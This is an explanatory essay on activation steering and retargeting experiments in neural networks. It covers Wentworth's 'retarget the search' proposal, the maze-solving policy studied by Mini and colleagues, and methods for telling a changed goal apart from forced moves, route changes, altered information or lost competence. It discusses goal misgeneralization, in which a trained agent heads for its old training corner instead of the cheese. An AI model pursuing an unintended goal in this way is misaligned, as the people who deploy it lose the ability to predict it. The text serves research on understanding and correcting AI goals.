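# Steering Interventions That Change Behavior Without Changing the Pursued Goal

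## What a retargeting experiment is meant to show

Activation steering changes a trained neural network's behavior while it runs. Researchers edit some of the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output, without changing its weights. In a retargeting experiment, they choose a target, make an edit meant to direct the network toward it, and check whether the network reaches it.

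When an edit brings a network to a chosen place, researchers often take this as proof that the network holds a goal, separate from its skill at reaching goals, and that the edit replaced that goal with another. That reading is sometimes right, but an edit can also bring the network there without changing what it normally pursues, and the network's behavior can look the same in both cases.

Interest in goals comes from AI safety. A system may do well in every test and still pursue an unintended goal once conditions change, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes but sometimes went to the corner where the cheese used to be. They argued that understanding a system's goals would help predict its behavior in new situations.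 If goals were also editable, researchers could replace a bad one without retraining the system.

### Policies, layers and activations

A policy is a trained network's rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For example, a game-playing network might take an image of the screen and output 0.7 for "up", 0.2 for "right" and 0.05 each for "left" and "down". Reinforcement learning builds a policy by making actions more probable when reward tends to follow them. A language model also has a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

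The network computes in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones. These internal numbers are called activations, and unlike the network's weights, they change with each input. The maze network has about 3.5 million weights, and a single layer halfway through it produces 32,768 activations for each picture of a maze.

Some notation helps with the edits. Write $h(s)$ for the activations that one layer produces in situation $s$, and $g$ for everything the later layers do with them. If all the information passes through that layer, the policy is

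$$\pi(a \mid s) = g_a(h(s)),$$

the probability that the later layers give to action $a$. Steering works because $g$ runs on whatever numbers it receives. Replace $h(s)$ with some other list $h'$, and the rest of the network computes an action from $h'$, whether or not any real situation would have produced it.

### Three ways to edit

The simplest edit overwrites the activation $h_i(s)$ at a chosen position $i$ in the list with a chosen number $c$. Mini and colleagues set one of those 32,768 activations to +5.5, and the network often moved toward the region of the maze that matched the edited position.

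Adding a steering vector changes many activations at once. A steering vector $v$ is a fixed set of numbers, one for each activation in the layer, and the edit replaces $h(s)$ with $h(s) + \alpha v$, where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers commonly get $v$ by running the network on two inputs that differ in the quality of interest and subtracting one set of activations from the other. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this method for language models. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts and adds the difference at one position in the text, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs and adds the average at every position the model generates. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a vector another way,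 from prompts that paired English words with their Spanish translations. With this vector, a language model translated even when the example pairs in its prompt were scrambled.

In patching, the researcher runs the network on a second input $s'$, saves some of the activations, and writes them over the corresponding ones while the network processes $s$. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher copies in activations from "The Louvre is in" and measures how far the answer moves toward "Paris". The choice of second input determines what the patch can reveal. If the second input were the Italian for "The Colosseum is in", the landmark would stay the same, and the patch would show where the model keeps track of the language.

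These edits differ in how far they can take a network from its usual states. A patched value is one that the network produces on some input, though it may appear alongside activations it would never normally occur with. Hand-set values and steering vectors can create activations that the network never produces, because the researcher chooses their size. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt would produce the activations that a language model has after a steering vector is added.

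### Retargeting the search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search*, a 2022 blog post by John Wentworth, is an influential statement of the hope that people could replace a network's goal. Wentworth researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. His plan rests on two assumptions.

Wentworth makes two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different minds which learn about the same world tend to form the same concepts. If it holds, a capable AI will have an internal concept for something worth aiming it at, such as human values or what the user intends. The second is that training will produce a general-purpose search process inside the system that can work toward many different goals. Wentworth took this assumption from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an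 earlier paper on networks that learn to run their own optimization procedures.

Given both, the plan has few steps. Find the concept, find the search process, and wire the first into the second as its target.

Alignment researchers commonly distinguish outer alignment, which means choosing the right objective, from inner alignment, which means making sure the trained system pursues it. Inner alignment can fail because training can produce a system that pursues something that was merely correlated with the objective during training. Wentworth claimed that retargeting, if it worked, would eliminate the inner problem, because the engineer would set the internal target directly. The outer problem would remain, and he did not think the plan was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expected engineers to have to retarget the system repeatedly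 during training, before a badly aimed system could get established. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), retargeting was still the last step of his program at the end of 2025, and most of the effort was going into the theory of natural abstraction that the earlier steps need.

A retargeting experiment tests the second assumption, which Wentworth explained in a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). A general-purpose search process takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. A route planner, for example, can find a road between Los Angeles and Seattle, and can use the same machinery to find one between two other cities. Because the goal is an input, it has its own location, and one can change what is there without changing the planner.

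Wentworth argued that training favors compact solutions, and that a system facing varied problems can be compact by reusing a few general parts, such as search. Search also benefits from calling itself on smaller problems. For example, a planner finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle might first find one to Sacramento. Such a planner must accept new destinations all the time, even if its overall destination never changes. Ivan Vendrov commented under the follow-up that it had made him more inclined to expect search in trained networks. He still rejected the compactness argument, at least for current machine learning, and noted that the self-calling argument applies only to recurrent networks, which can run the same component repeatedly. The transformer, the design behind most language models, has no such loop within a single pass.

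### The objection about proposals

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a more basic doubt in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A network with a fixed amount of computation cannot evaluate every possible plan and pick the best. It might compare ten candidates, or a million, but then most of the ability lies in whatever generated those candidates. Suppose a navigation device only ever generates routes to gas stations. If its selection rule is changed to prefer the route that ends closest to a hospital, it will still consider only gas stations and will take you to the one nearest the hospital.

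Wentworth answered that the shortcuts that make search tractable depend mostly on the environment and much less on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the destination, ignoring walls, is a useful guide to which corridors to try first, whatever the start and end points. Shah replied that training a system around a single goal would strongly favor shortcuts specific to that goal. The two then found that they had been picturing different systems. Shah had in mind a network that is one big search toward a fixed objective. Wentworth was thinking of a search routine that the rest of the network calls repeatedly with different subproblems, and he proposed to replace only the goal of the "outermost call". Shah allowed that a network could have this structure and that retargeting might work on it, but he still expected real systems to be tuned closely to their training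 tasks, with search playing a minor role.

Another commenter illustrated the point with Stockfish, a chess program. Its search could in principle aim at anything, but its strength comes from heuristics for judging whether a move leads to a win. If it were told to maximize the number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Defenders of the proposal answered that the AI systems worth worrying about must generalize broadly and so cannot be that specialized.

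That answer concerns future systems with very wide abilities. It is much less reassuring for someone editing a network that has learned one task, because training may never have favored keeping the goal separate from the habits that serve it. Such a network may have no separate goal to replace. An edit could still change where the network goes by acting on the part that proposes moves.

### The inference and its gap

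Suppose a network normally goes to A, but goes to B after a researcher edits one layer. The usual interpretation is that something in the edited layer represented the target, and later layers worked out how to reach whatever it represented. On this interpretation, the edit changed the target from A to B and left the planning unchanged, so the network has a goal that its planning uses and that can be replaced.

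Many edits change a policy's behavior, and most of them would work even if the policy had no goal. Suppose a policy chooses evenly among four directions in an open room, and an edit only raises the score for "up" by 3 before the network turns scores into probabilities. The probability of "up" rises from 0.25 to about 0.87. If a target is ten squares straight up, the chance of walking directly there rises from about one in a million to about one in four. An experimenter who recorded only arrivals would see a great success, but the edited policy would walk upward just as readily if the target were to the left.

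Careful users of these methods already draw narrow conclusions from them. Heimersheim and Nanda say that a successful patch shows that the patched activations deal with the difference between the two inputs, but guarantees nothing for other kinds of input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a related point about refusal in language models. Researchers have found a single direction in the activations that makes a model refuse more or fewer requests, but this doesn't show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

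Shih and colleagues give an example of stronger evidence. They trained language models to keep a running record of a state while applying a sequence of operations to it. Then they edited the internal representation of one recorded state without changing the visible text. In the two versions of the task, the model's next step followed from the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for matched edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next operation, the result changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had only pushed the model toward a particular answer.

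Their translation vector did much worse on a comparable question. In Llama, an open language model from Meta, it restored 82% of the researchers' benchmark effect, and the model responded to it selectively. But it had to be 26 times as large as the typical difference between the model's activations on scrambled and correct prompts. At that natural size, it did almost nothing. The researchers picked this setting because steering worked well there, so the result is weak evidence of how common such cases are. It does show that an edit can succeed, and pass a test of selectivity, without recreating the internal state that normally produces the behavior.

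In a retargeting experiment on a network that moves toward targets, the experimenter first states which outcome the edit should change and which observations would count against that. The experimenter then makes the edit and scores it against what the unedited network does when the thing it normally pursues really is at the target. Even with a good score, the edit may not have changed the goal. It may be forcing single moves, dictating a route, imitating the sight of something the network is drawn to, or pushing the activations out of their normal range. The last step is to test for these possibilities by changing the route, adding an obstacle, starting the network somewhere else, and removing the edit partway through, since each possibility predicts a different failure under these controls.

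## Deciding what would count as a changed goal

An experimenter who can adjust the strength of an edit has many chances to find an apparent success. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. Someone who tried a range of strengths before naming the intended goal could report any of the four as a success. Experimenters should therefore state their claim before making the edit, including the target, the kinds of layout, the size of the edit and the behavior that would prove the claim wrong.

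The team behind the maze study did something like this before publishing. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout, who led the team, asked readers to put probabilities on what the team would find. One question was whether the team could steer the network to a range of destinations in at least 75% of random mazes by hand-editing no more than a given share of its activations, with limits from 0.01% to 10%. That claim is specific enough to fail. Another question was whether someone could change what the agent was trying to do without affecting its general ability to solve mazes. One reader put this at about 12%, provided the edit did "something more nontrivial than editing where it perceives the cheese". Changing a network's target is different from changing its information about the target, even if both lead it to the same square.

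### Five edits that all reach B

Picture a corridor that loops around a single block of wall, with a dead end off its top-left corner.

```
A  #  #
.  .  .
.  #  .
S  .  B
```

The network has learned to seek cheese. It starts at S, and the cheese lies in the dead end at A, where the game ends. The experimenter wants to send the network to B, an empty square. Without intervention, the network walks three squares up to A. It could also reach A by a seven-step route that starts to the right and passes B. At least five edits would bring it to B.

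One edit changes only the next move, by raising the score for "right" at every position. Two moves to the right happen to end at B.

Another edit changes the route by making the network prefer the counterclockwise way around the loop, so it walks through B and continues to the cheese. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a network to reach one goal in a small grid with two routes, then added a steering vector to make it prefer the upper one. The share of runs that took the upper route rose from 0.43 to 0.82, while the average path grew only from 4.36 steps to 4.54. With an edit in a random direction, the share was 0.45. The network's destination never changed. Edits to an agent's internal plan, like those in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), can have the same kind of effect in a box-pushing puzzle. Nobody could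 see this effect in the mazes that Mini and colleagues used, because those mazes have no loops. Exactly one path joins any two squares, so a network that takes a different path must end up somewhere else.

An edit can also change the network's information about where its goal object is. In that case the network still goes for cheese, but it walks to B because the later layers now compute as if the cheese were there. This description fits only if the later layers use the edited numbers as a location. Shih and colleagues set the same condition for any claim that an edit has changed an internal state.

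A steered agent can seem to have a new goal when it may still be pursuing the old one. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that learned to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. The researchers then put it in a maze without locks, with one object at the end of each of four arms. It went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key first 94% of the time. Activations in that layer naturally rise as the agent collects things, and in one group of them the average climbed from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. The researchers think the added constant imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone and green comes next. If so, the agent was still collecting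 keys in the usual order, but with wrong information about how far it had got. The researchers are not certain that the edit works through the network's normal way of choosing a target.

The fourth possibility is a change in the goal itself, which retargeting experiments are meant to produce. The network correctly represents the cheese as being at A but goes to B anyway, from wherever it starts and by whatever path is open.

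Finally, the edit may damage the network's general competence, which can be mistaken for a changed goal. Starting from S, a network that picks among the four moves at random reaches B before the cheese two times in three, because B is closer and the loop leads to it from both sides. Lost competence can also hide a real success, because an edit that installed a new goal and damaged navigation would look much like one that only damaged navigation. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize measures that confuse having a goal with being able to reach it.

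### What each explanation predicts

Changing the route, adding an obstacle, moving the start, and removing the edit partway through all help to tell these explanations apart. The predictions below assume that the real cheese stays at A.

| What the edit changed | New-route test | Obstacle test | New-start test | Release test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | Repeats the move, misses B | Pushes against the block | Repeats the move, misses B | Heads for A |
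| Route | Misses B, ends at A | Turns back, ends at A | Ends at A | Takes the shorter way to A |
| Information about the goal object | Reaches B | Goes around to B | Reaches B | Heads for A once it registers the cheese there |
| Goal | Reaches B | Goes around to B | Reaches B | Heads for A, unless memory holds the new goal |
| General competence | Wanders | Wanders | Wanders | Recovers, heads for A |

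The release test is weak for a network without memory. Such a network computes each move from the current picture alone, so it returns to its old behavior as soon as the edit is removed, whatever the edit did. If a network with memory keeps heading for B after the edit is removed, the edit has left a lasting change in its memory.

Changed information and a changed goal would produce the same results on the other three tests, so the experimenter also has to look inside the network to tell them apart. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this for an unedited language model that walked through grids toward a goal square. They trained a small classifier to read from the model's activations what it registered on each square, and used the result as the model's own map. Of the moves that were wrong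 in the real grid, 57.9% on average were right on that map. Much of what looked like poor pursuit of the goal was pursuit of the goal with an inaccurate map. An experimenter could read an edited network in the same way. If the cheese has moved to B on the decoded map, the edit changed the network's information. Whether a simple maze network has any motive separate from that information is disputed.

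### Acting as if the cheese were at B

Under a working definition that covers these tests, the edited policy pursues target B if, across many layouts and starting points, it acts as the unedited policy does when the cheese is actually at B. Testing many layouts and starting points keeps the result from depending on one lucky run.

Write $s$ for a situation, meaning a layout, the network's position in it, and the cheese in its usual place. Write $s_B$ for the same situation with the cheese moved to B. If $\pi$ is the unedited policy and $\pi_{\text{edit}}$ the edited one, the average difference in action probabilities over $N$ situations is

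$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|\pi_{\text{edit}}(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s_B)\right|.$$

$D$ is 0 when the edited network gives each move the same probability as the reference does, and 1 when no move ever has nonzero probability under both.

The small grid shows why "it arrived at B" is a weaker claim. Suppose each policy takes the shortest route to its target and splits evenly between two equally short routes. Averaged over the seven open squares other than A and B, $D$ is 1 for the unedited network with the cheese still at A, 0.5 for the edit that always pushes right, about 0.57 for the edit that dictates the counterclockwise route, and about 0.71 for random wandering. Yet starting from S, the push-right edit always reaches B, the counterclockwise edit always passes through it, and random wandering gets there before the cheese two times in three. Arrival is only one outcome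 from one starting point, while $D$ also counts the squares where a network pursuing B should have gone down.

Mini and colleagues ran this reference condition by leaving the network unedited and putting real cheese on each target square in turn. The cheese drew the network more strongly than any of their edits did, so they concluded that the network had other cheese-seeking parts they had not found. In their edited runs, they removed the cheese from the maze to reduce variance. Leaving it at A is a harder test, because the real cheese can still attract the network.

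A perfect maze-solver would be a poor reference, because mistakes the network already made before the edit would be counted as effects of the edit. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested chose a best move 97.3% of the time in grids seven squares wide, but only 78.7% of the time in grids fifteen squares wide. An edit would therefore look worse in the larger grids when compared with perfect play, even if it had worked equally well in both.

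The choice of situations matters as much as the formula. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good for getting cheese, so pursuing it looks the same as walking randomly. A layout where A and B lie in the same direction has a similar problem, because an edit that does nothing would score well there. Such layouts can be excluded by also computing $D$ for the unedited network, with the cheese left at A, and dropping those where it is close to 0.

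Averaging over every square can also hide a real effect. Mini and colleagues used such an average to test the eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese, where a channel is a 16-by-16 sheet of activations laid out like the maze. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze and measured how much the action probabilities changed. The average change was 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and 1.26% when it could be anywhere. For eleven channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The cheese-tracking channels show a difference in the expected direction, but it is tiny. The effect was much clearer at decision squares, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. There, activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the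 cheese was in the same place. Experimenters should average decision squares separately and choose them before seeing the results.

Even an excellent score applies only to the kinds of layout tested. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived theoretical bounds on what can be predicted about an agent in new environments from its behavior alone, even assuming that a model of the world guides its choices. An experiment can support the claim "pursues B in mazes with loops, up to fifteen squares wide", which is much narrower than "pursues B".

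### When the goal is a new kind of thing

The definition can be used to check whether an edit has moved the network's usual goal to a new place, but not whether a cheese-seeking network now seeks something else, because no placement of the cheese shows how a network seeking something else would behave.

Before making any edits, one small project set out to make an agent that had learned to collect red keys collect blue or purple ones instead, without retraining. The agent had not trained to collect either color. The plan was to find the part of the network that held the current goal and change it. The fallback was to take that part from a copy trained on blue keys and splice it into a copy trained on red ones.

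These two claims need different references. The splice already has one, the copy that collects blue keys. For a new color, the experimenter has to train another copy with reward for that color. The edited agent should then make the same choices as that copy, wherever the keys are. The experimenter should also state what result to expect by chance. The project's grid held three keys of different colors, and picking up any of them ended the episode, so an agent that had lost its color preference but still picked up keys would take the purple one about a third of the time.

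The experimenter also needs to define "purple key" precisely. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follows up an experiment in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line generally chose a yellow gem over a red line. An agent edited to collect purple keys might likewise collect anything purple, so the test needs a purple ball next to a red key. The copy trained as a reference needs the same check, because it could have learned the wrong feature too. Rajcic and Søgaard go much further, asking whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal pursuit objectively. Comparing the edited agent with a named reference doesn't answer their objection, but it does specify what the experimenter is claiming.

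*Searching for Goals*, a blog post about an agent trained on Craftax, a 2D game inspired by Minecraft, gives an example of a trained reference. The author continued training copies of the agent on altered rewards, such as reward only for killing cows. Copying the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights, out of about 5 million, into the original agent made it earn as much under the new reward as the retrained copy did. An attempt to steer the original agent's activations toward other goals had failed. The successful edit changed weights, and the author compared total reward rather than individual moves, but the retrained copies still gave a standard for a kind of goal where moving objects around could not provide one. The author did not conclude that the agent had a goal slot that could hold any target. The copied weights seemed to be tied to particular goals, and may only have strengthened reflexes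 the agent already had, such as gathering coal.

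## Making the edit and scoring arrival at the target

The maze study by Mini and colleagues was the first full retargeting experiment on a trained policy. Its edit and score are simple enough to check by hand. At least one later survey has drawn stronger conclusions from the result than the data support.

### The network and its training corner

The network came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Di Langosco et al. wanted to show that an agent can keep its skills in new conditions and still go to the wrong place. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested in 2019 testing this with a goal that always sits in the same part of a maze. Di Langosco et al. trained fifteen networks on randomly generated mazes. For network $n$, the cheese was always in the top-right $n \times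 n$ squares.

Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with $n = 5$. It had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, where reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere.

At every step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier steps. Its fifteen main layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across their input. The activations therefore keep the layout of the maze, and an activation near the top right of a channel depends mostly on what is near the top right of the image. This lets an experimenter target a place in the maze by editing the activations at the matching position.

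The mouse has five actions, four moves and standing still, but the network has fifteen outputs because Di Langosco et al. used the same design for all their games. Two of the moves have three outputs each, the other two have one each, and seven outputs do nothing. A scoring program has to add up the outputs for each action first. Otherwise, a shift between two outputs for the same move would count as a change in behavior.

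Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using only three distances, including the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The unedited network's behavior therefore depends heavily on the layout, so an experimenter can't assume a single default behavior to compare the edit with.

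### Finding the channels that track the cheese

To find a place to edit, the team looked at a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network. They moved the cheese around in a maze and found that the positive activations in eleven channels, including channel 55, moved with it.

Choosing channels by eye is quick, but a channel can track the cheese without affecting what the network does. The team checked the eleven channels by patching them with activations from a second maze with different walls.

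If the channels encode only the location of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from another maze should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place, however different the walls are. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network should act as if the cheese in its own maze had moved there.

The gap at decision squares, 40% against 11% across 200 mazes, is good evidence that these channels carry the cheese's location to later layers. They also carry something else, because the 11% occurred when nothing about the cheese had changed.

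The 40% is harder to judge. Even a perfect edit might not reach 100%, because the new location may lie down the same corridor, or the network may head for the corner wherever the cheese is. A useful comparison would be the share of mazes in which actually moving the cheese to the second location changes the most likely action. If that share were 45%, patching would change the action almost as often as moving the cheese does, but if it were 90%, patching would change it less than half as often.

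The averages over every open square in 30 mazes give weaker evidence. They are small partly because most squares lie in corridors, where the network has one sensible move. But that does not explain why the change with the cheese in the same place (0.88%) was 70% as large as the change with the cheese anywhere (1.26%), and larger than the change from random channels (0.60%).

Mini and colleagues acknowledged in their blog post that these numbers were weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely right. They suspected they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on behavior in general. Channel 55 alone gave 0.18% and 0.31%, while channel 52, which they chose at random, gave 0.06% both times.

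These averages matter because they test the claim at squares that nobody selected. They rule out the strict hypothesis that the eleven channels affect behavior only through the cheese's location. The decision-square result supports a looser hypothesis, that the channels affect behavior at those squares mainly through the cheese's location. An experimenter should report both results and not quote the 40% alone as proof of the strict hypothesis.

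Another way to find a place to edit is to train linear probes, simple classifiers that predict some quantity from the activations. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a blog post about an agent trained on Craftax, tried this with guesses at the agent's current goal, such as the next type of item it would gather or the next square it would interact with. The researchers planned to use the probes' vectors as steering vectors. They compared each probe with one trained on the agent's raw input, because a probe can look successful when the answer is already visible in that input, and its vector may not correspond to anything the agent uses.

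### Setting one activation

To aim the single-activation edit at the target square, the experimenter finds the corresponding position in channel 55 and sets the activation there to +5.5 at every step of the episode.

The game grid is 25 squares wide but channel 55 is only 16 positions wide, so some neighboring squares share one activation. If two targets share an activation, their edits are identical, and no version of this method could send the network to one and not the other. A claim that the method steers the network to exact squares would therefore be too strong.

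The team also replaced all of channel 55 with made-up values, a large positive one at the target and slightly negative ones everywhere else. This redirected the network about as well as changing one activation did, and made it slightly less attracted to the real cheese. The positive value at the target evidently caused most of the redirection.

Mini and colleagues picked +5.5 by trying a range of sizes and optimizing by hand on a single maze. Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese, so the edit is about nine times as large as the signal it copies. They chose +1.0 for editing all eleven channels at once and +2.3 for editing the seven they considered most effective. They chose these sizes to increase the score they then reported.

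Their quantitative tests used the first 100 mazes, which included the one they had tuned on. One maze in a hundred hardly affects an average, but tuning on test mazes is a serious problem when there are fewer mazes or more settings to adjust. Poupart and colleagues handled this better in their two-route grid. They fixed which layers to edit before fitting anything, and they chose the strength using only separate validation data.

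In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) barely had to choose the size of the edit. They trained transformers to solve mazes written as text, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Some features represented a particular opening between two squares. They switched such a feature on by setting it to the largest value it had reached in a small set of ordinary mazes, or off by setting it to zero. They tested each feature on 200 examples, and the model often planned a path as if it were in a different maze. Switching features on worked better than switching them off.

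They edited the model's map, not its target, so this isn't a retargeting result. But their rule for setting the size of the edit would still apply to retargeting, and it leaves the experimenter much less room to search for a lucky setting. They also checked that passing the activations through the autoencoder without changing any feature left the model's behavior the same. Any edit made through such a tool needs this check, because the tool itself might be causing the effect.

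### Scoring the walk

Mini and colleagues scored each edit by how strongly the edited policy favored walking straight to the target. Let the only path from the start to target $B$ have $t$ steps, let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_t$ be the squares along it, and let $a_i$ be the move that leads from $s_i$ to the next square. The score is

$$P(B \mid \pi) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

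The product is the probability of walking to $B$ without a wrong move or pause. Its $t$-th root is the geometric mean of the action probabilities. If the policy takes every correct step with probability 0.8, the score is 0.8 whether the path has five steps or fifty. Without the root, distant targets would score close to zero just because they are distant.

On mazes 13 squares wide, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Editing more channels worked better even when the edit to channel 55 alone was larger. Both scores were lower than the score with real cheese on the target.

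A score of 0.647 is a probability per step, not the probability of reaching the target. At that score, the probability of a direct ten-step walk is $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3%. At 0.695 it is 2.6%. To walk ten steps directly half the time, the network would need a score of about 0.93.

A network can also reach the target without walking directly to it. If the path is a corridor with no side branches, a network that steps forward with probability 0.647 and back with probability 0.353 will reach the target after about 30 steps on average. Another network could also score 0.647 by taking nine of the ten steps with certainty and making the correct turn at the one fork only 1.3% of the time, but it would almost always end up somewhere else. The two networks have the same score and the same chance of a direct walk, but only the first has been successfully retargeted.

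This matters in mazes because corridors are long and forks are few. If an edit leaves the network's general skill intact, the network will do well in the corridors wherever the target is, so most of the evidence about the target comes from the forks. The root makes this problem worse on long paths. If the network makes the one important turn only 1.3% of the time and every other step is certain, the score is 0.65 over ten steps and 0.92 over fifty. The experimenter should therefore list the probabilities at the forks next to the average.

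The formula also requires a single path to the target. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* replaces the cheese task's maze generator with randomly placed blocks, so a perfect agent may follow any of several shortest paths. If the target is five squares up and five to the right in an open room, a policy that picks evenly between "up" and "right" whenever both bring it closer will always arrive in exactly ten steps, but it scores only 0.54 along the path that alternates between the two moves. In such layouts, one should use the probability of arriving by any path, or compare action probabilities with the reference condition square by square.

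### The pull of the training corner

The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and the unedited network tends to go toward the top right, so any target on the path between those corners gets a high score without an edit. Because of this base-rate problem, an edit that does nothing will seem to work if most of the targets in a test lie on or near that path.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, re-examined a maze network from the same family and found the pull toward the corner even in mazes with no cheese. In one such maze, the network gave "up" a probability of more than 80%. To test whether it was just biased toward going up, they tried a layout where it could go up or left, and left brought it closer to the corner. It chose left with 96% probability. In a maze with cheese at the bottom left, it still chose "right" 69% of the time.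 Each result comes from a single maze, so the exact numbers mean little, but the results agree with what Mini and colleagues saw in thousands of runs.

The pull toward the corner also acts after the edited layer. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a blog post about the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer push the agent up, right, down or left. These channels led to the cheese when it was in the training corner, but often still pointed to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An edit halfway through the network has to change the output of these later channels, and it may fail to do so even if it correctly changes the network's representation of where the cheese is.

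The network also doesn't always go to the exact corner. In the maze that Mini and colleagues used for tuning, it settles well below the corner, and they admitted that they had at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. An experimenter therefore has to run the unedited network in each maze to measure the base rate, rather than assume that it goes to the corner by default.

Success was lower for target squares farther from the path to the corner. With the seven-channel edit, the average score was about 0.9 for squares on the path, below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it, and about 0.2 beyond that. Over ten steps, a score of 0.9 gives a 35% chance of a direct walk, and a score of 0.3 gives about one in 170,000. An average such as 0.647 combines squares near the path and far from it, so a different mix of targets would change the average even with the same edit.

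Single mazes can also mislead about how maze size affects retargetability. The team's first publication showed three randomly generated mazes. They described one as not very retargetable and remarked that another, larger one seemed to allow more retargeting. When they later measured the average score across 100 mazes, it fell as the mazes got larger.

### Dividing by the unedited score

To correct for the base rate, Mini and colleagues divided the edited network's score at each target by the unedited network's score there:

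$$R(B) = \frac{P(B \mid \pi_{\text{edit}})}{P(B \mid \pi)}.$$

Targets on the way to the corner now count for little. If the unedited network already scores 0.9 on one, the ratio cannot exceed 1.11. The ratio peaked at about 5 for targets near the path and then fell with distance, but it stayed above 1. So the edit made arrival at the target more likely at every distance, which the base rate alone cannot explain.

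An edit can have a high ratio and still leave almost no chance of arriving at the target. For example, raising the score from 0.05 to 0.25 gives a ratio of 5, but the chance of a direct ten-step walk is then about one in a million.

An edit can raise the ratio above 1 without making the network head for the target. Suppose the target is ten steps away. The first five steps follow the route to the corner, and the unedited network takes each with probability 0.95. The other five lead away from the corner, and it takes each with probability 0.02. The unedited network's score is about 0.14. If an edit makes the network pick among its five actions at random, the edited network's score is 0.2, and the ratio is 1.45. Far from the path, where the unedited network almost never goes, any edit that makes its usual actions less likely can raise the ratio. The modest ratios at large distances are therefore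 the weakest part of the evidence, and interpreting them as a change of target requires running the same calculation on a random control.

Distance is also confounded with maze size. Small mazes have no squares far from the path, so the far end of the curve is based on fewer squares, all from large mazes. Comparing targets at several distances within mazes of one size would separate the two effects.

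The ratio also has no upper reference. The unedited network often ignores real cheese that is far from the training corner. In most of the examples where the team patched in activations from a maze with the cheese at the bottom right, the network went to the top right anyway. It would be unfair to blame the edit for missing a target that the network would also miss if the cheese really were there. A more informative number is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

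$$G(B) = \frac{P(B \mid \pi_{\text{edit}}) - P(B \mid \pi)}{P_{\text{cheese}}(B) - P(B \mid \pi)},$$

where $P_{\text{cheese}}(B)$ is the unedited network's score with real cheese at $B$. If the network scores 0.4 without the edit, 0.6 with it and 0.8 with real cheese, then $G$ is 0.5. Where real cheese barely changes the score, $G$ is unstable, and those targets should be left out, with the number of them reported. Here too a random control can score above 0, so it is worth printing the control's value next to the edit's.

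The team wrote that the edit "can only partially retarget the policy" and showed a maze where it failed. When asked in the comments how often an edit could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes, TurnTrout guessed 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, without having calculated the rates. Both guesses are well below the 75% in the question the team had asked readers before publishing, though that question covered random mazes and a range of destinations.

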